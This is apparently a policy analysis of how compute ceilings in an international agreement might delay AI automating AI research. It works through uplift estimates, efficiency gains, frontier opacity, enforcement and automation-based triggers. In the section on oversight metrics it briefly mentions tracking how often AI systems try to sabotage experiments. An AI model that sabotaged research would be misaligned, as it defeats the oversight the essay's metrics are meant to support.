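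Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic in August, and even on the slow view, the company could pass the halfway mark in 2027 while people still supervise all of the work. The share of work that AI does without supervision would therefore be a better trigger for reconsidering them.

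## What the evidence means for setting a compute ceiling

Suppose governments set a compute ceiling ten times above today's frontier. If AI research is four years from full automation at the recent pace of progress, the ceiling would prevent automation for roughly three to six years. If automation is one year away, the ceiling is already too high to prevent it. Drafters can't tell from the evidence on uplift which case is closer to the truth, and the two cases differ by a factor of 1,000 in training compute.

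### From capability to training compute

The ECI offers a way to turn distance from automation into compute. The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, tenfold growth in either compute or efficiency adds 15 points. More generally:

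points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency)

The public frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, so a year of progress is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in compute. We did the rest of this calculation ourselves.

If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling every year, the frontier would still gain about 7 points a year. If AI doubled the growth rate of efficiency, from 3x to 9x a year, the frontier would gain about 14 points a year, which is as fast as it has recently advanced without a ceiling.

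The table applies this to three possible distances from automation. The two middle columns give the highest ceiling that would still prevent automation after two years, as a multiple of today's frontier.

| Distance at the recent pace | Compute needed with today's methods | Two-year ceiling, efficiency grows 3x a year | Two-year ceiling, efficiency grows 9x a year | How long a ceiling at today's frontier lasts |
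|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10x | 1.1x | 0.12x | 1 to 2 years |
| Two years | 100x | 11x | 1.2x | 2 to 4 years |
| Four years | 10,000x | 1,100x | 120x | 4 to 8 years |

None of these ceilings includes a safety margin. The last row is especially uncertain, because it assumes that the relationship between compute and capability holds for another 60 points.

Efficiency could grow faster than 9x a year. Cotra estimated that methods would have to improve at least 2.5 times as fast as before to explain the doubled pace at Anthropic. That would raise efficiency growth from 3x a year to about 16x, which would add 18 points a year with training compute frozen. This is one person's reading of one company's progress, but it shows that a ceiling might not slow a company much if AI is already speeding up its research.

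### Small differences in uplift become large differences in compute

Nobody knows how many years away automation is, so drafters might try to infer it from uplift. Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder shows how much the answer depends on which uplift estimate they choose. We varied his figure for present uplift, kept his five-month doubling time and 20x target, and counted each year until automation as a tenfold increase in compute.

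| Present uplift | Origin of the figure | Months until 20x | Room above the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | Low end of the discounted estimate for Claude Mythos Preview | 33 | 550x |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate for coding | 21 | 60x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff on Mythos Preview | 13 | 13x |
| 10x | Cotra's guess after METR's assessment | 5 | 3x |

Some of this spread reflects real growth during 2026, and the figures don't all measure the same kind of uplift. An Automated Coder would also arrive before full automation, so the true room for more compute is larger in every row. But the doubling time is just as uncertain as the uplift. With a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 3.5 months leaves room for 17x more compute, and one of ten months for 3,500x. Estimates that all look reasonable therefore lead to ceilings that differ by three orders of magnitude.

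### Locating the frontier

A treaty needs to state its ceiling as a number of FLOP. If the ceiling is a multiple of the frontier, drafters can calculate that number only if they know how much compute the frontier models used. Chan and colleagues note that many companies stopped disclosing this in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. No reliable public estimate seems to exist for any of the leading closed models of 2026.

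*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposed limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Without the companies' figures, outsiders can't be sure that even the highest limit is above the frontier.

Unreleased models make a ceiling harder to set. If the best private model is six months ahead of the best public one, automation is about 7 points closer than it appears from public models, and the room for a ceiling is about a third as large. An agreement would probably have to require companies to report the compute and test scores of their internal models before anyone could choose a ceiling.

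### Efficiency gains that need scale

A ceiling might also slow improvements in methods, and would then last longer than the first table implies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements from that period. Together, the improvements made training less than ten times as efficient at this scale.

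The gains were larger for larger models. Most came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of large models in 2023, the gain from switching to early transformers was 352x. Better balancing of model size against training data gave a further 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

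A company that can't train larger models would miss further gains of this kind. It might not even discover them, since a method that works best at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

Their experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. They also did not study any methods from after 2023, which leaves out most of the reinforcement learning used to train recent models.

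Cunningham and colleagues also object that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. Under a long-lasting ceiling, developers would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount of compute, as academic researchers already do. I expect a ceiling would slow progress in methods at first, but I wouldn't count on that slowdown to keep the ceiling effective for many years.

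### What slower compute growth might do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the effect of a compute slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency improves only through compute spent on experiments. Both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

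future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute grew half as fast, horizons would take twice as long to double. A test of part of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two openly available model families. As predicted, horizons rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, though they levelled off a little for the largest models.

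In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, the model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A ceiling on training compute alone would have a different effect, because compute for experiments could keep growing. We used an estimate that efficiency grows 3.5x a year and assumed that training compute had been growing 4x to 5x a year. Better methods would then account for slightly less than half of past growth in horizons, so freezing training compute would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 15. If compute for experiments also stopped growing, horizons in this model would eventually stop growing too.

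These estimated delays are probably too long because the model leaves out research labor. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace doubled without a matching jump in compute growth suggests that labor matters. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, in which compute limits would slow the growth of horizons somewhat and more investment in methods would make up part of the loss.

### The compute that agents use

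A ceiling on training compute doesn't count inference compute, which companies use to run finished models. A company at the ceiling could still run more research agents and have each one think for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

Running more AI agents can partly make up for using weaker ones. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If that is right, and holds over the 15 points lost by training a model with a tenth of the compute, a company could get the same amount of research from the weaker model by running about 9 to 90 times as many copies. The share of research compute that OpenAI gives to coding models has recently grown by even more than that.

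The trade-off probably doesn't hold for the hardest parts of research. METR's agents soon ran out of improvements on NanoGPT, and Cunningham and colleagues infer from this that extra inference currently adds little. If agents can't come up with a new training method, running a thousand of them may be no better than running ten. Still, a drafter who wants to limit automated research would have to track inference as well as training.

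### A ceiling below today's frontier

The most detailed proposal for a low ceiling is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

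They argue that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. If AI might cause human extinction, as they believe, losing some years of its benefits is a much smaller mistake. The spread of estimates above supports their claim that the dangerous level is unknown. A drafter who can't rule out that automation is a year away can't safely set the ceiling far above the current frontier. How to weigh the two mistakes depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which uplift studies can't show.

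A low ceiling also becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months. Each further tenfold cut in the ceiling would delay this by about two years, or one year if efficiency grew 9x a year. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Without such a ban, companies could use the powerful models they already have to look for better methods.

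Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry, end the US lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones under a low limit, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The hardest part is finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centers with at least about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) or the equivalent, but they may miss smaller ones, and we estimate that 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner.

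Scher and colleagues would deal with this by banning any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and by using whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and electricity records to find violations. That might work if the major powers cooperate closely, but it would be much more intrusive than monitoring only giant data centers.

### A ceiling with room above the frontier

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute proposals for a limit of 10^27 FLOP to Miotti and colleagues and to Aguirre. Of the listed proposals, these are the most likely to leave such room. A run of that size would take about a million H100s running for a month, so cheating would be much harder to hide. Companies could keep their products and improve them for a while, which might make governments more willing to sign.

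The slower forecasts are also a reason for a higher ceiling. If AI stays unreliable on real research tasks, as Naam expects, automation could be many years away. A ceiling below the frontier would then give up medical and economic benefits to prevent something that wasn't imminent, and it might lose support before it was needed.

But a high ceiling has no effect until companies reach it. If training compute grows 4x a year, a ceiling at ten times the frontier wouldn't limit anyone for about 20 months. By then, the total gain would be about 27 ECI points, or nearly two years of progress at the recent pace. Extra compute would account for only 15 of those points, and better methods for the rest.

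Drafters could instead start with a high ceiling and lower it every year. To keep the best permitted model from improving, the ceiling would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If it started at 10^27, it would reach 10^25 in about four years if it fell threefold a year, or in two years if it fell ninefold. Roughly 10,000 H100s can do 10^25 operations in a month, so enforcers would by then have to find clusters near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

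### A limit tied to measured automation

Governments could also agree on a limit in advance and impose it only when measurements show that AI is taking over research. They would need a way to stop training runs at short notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such a system a "Compute Pause Button". It would use licensing, supply controls or features of the chips to block runs above a threshold.

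With such a trigger, drafters wouldn't have to guess how far away automation is. AI companies already have similar triggers in their safety policies. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues report that a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Nearly all the researchers OpenAI asked preferred its newest model to such an engineer, so a trigger at that level might already have been met.

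Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, but they did not propose them as triggers for a treaty. Four concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten are relevant to how far automation has gone. The last column of the table combines their recommendations with our suggestions.

| Metric | Feasibility | Who could check it |
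|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Independent testers |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Independent researchers running trials |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Evaluators with access to training records |
| Staff reports of AI use and productivity | High | An outside survey organisation |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Governments, through confidential reports |
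| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Outsiders who supply the tracking software |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Partly the public, from sites like LinkedIn |
| Division of compute among training, experiments and agents | Moderate to high | Governments, through confidential reports |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Financial auditors |
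| Actions AI may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Inspectors comparing the rules with activity logs |

No single metric would make a good trigger. The number of researchers might even rise as automation approaches, because people become more valuable while a few tasks still require them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For a treaty, I would give most weight to the division of compute and to AI's role in decisions. The first would show a shift towards running agents, which a training ceiling doesn't cover, and the second comes closest to showing whether people still direct the research. But these are also among the metrics that companies would most want to keep secret.

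A binding trigger would give companies a reason to report less automation than they have. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the figures or collect them with standard methods. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders do this, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Under a treaty, inspectors would need the right to report to governments without the company's consent.

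Many of the metrics also lag behind events. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold, about four months after the earliest date METR considers plausible for meeting it. At twice the recent public pace, ECI would rise about 9 points in four months, equivalent to four times the effective compute. Automating the last human bottleneck might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics, so a trigger that requires clear evidence could come too late.

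Other rules would limit AI's help with research directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyses several that the AI Futures Project suggested. One would cap each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month, but outside assessors would have to judge that risk, and nobody can measure it. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for research that improves AI. Inspectors would need to know only which model the researchers were using.

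At the recent pace, a nine-month lag would mean doing research with models about 10 points weaker than the best available. Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to about half a point. A lag would weaken the feedback loop without anyone having to set a FLOP ceiling, but it would only delay automation. Governments would still have to decide how close to automation the newest models may come, and they would have to set that limit well short of automation to allow for late measurements.
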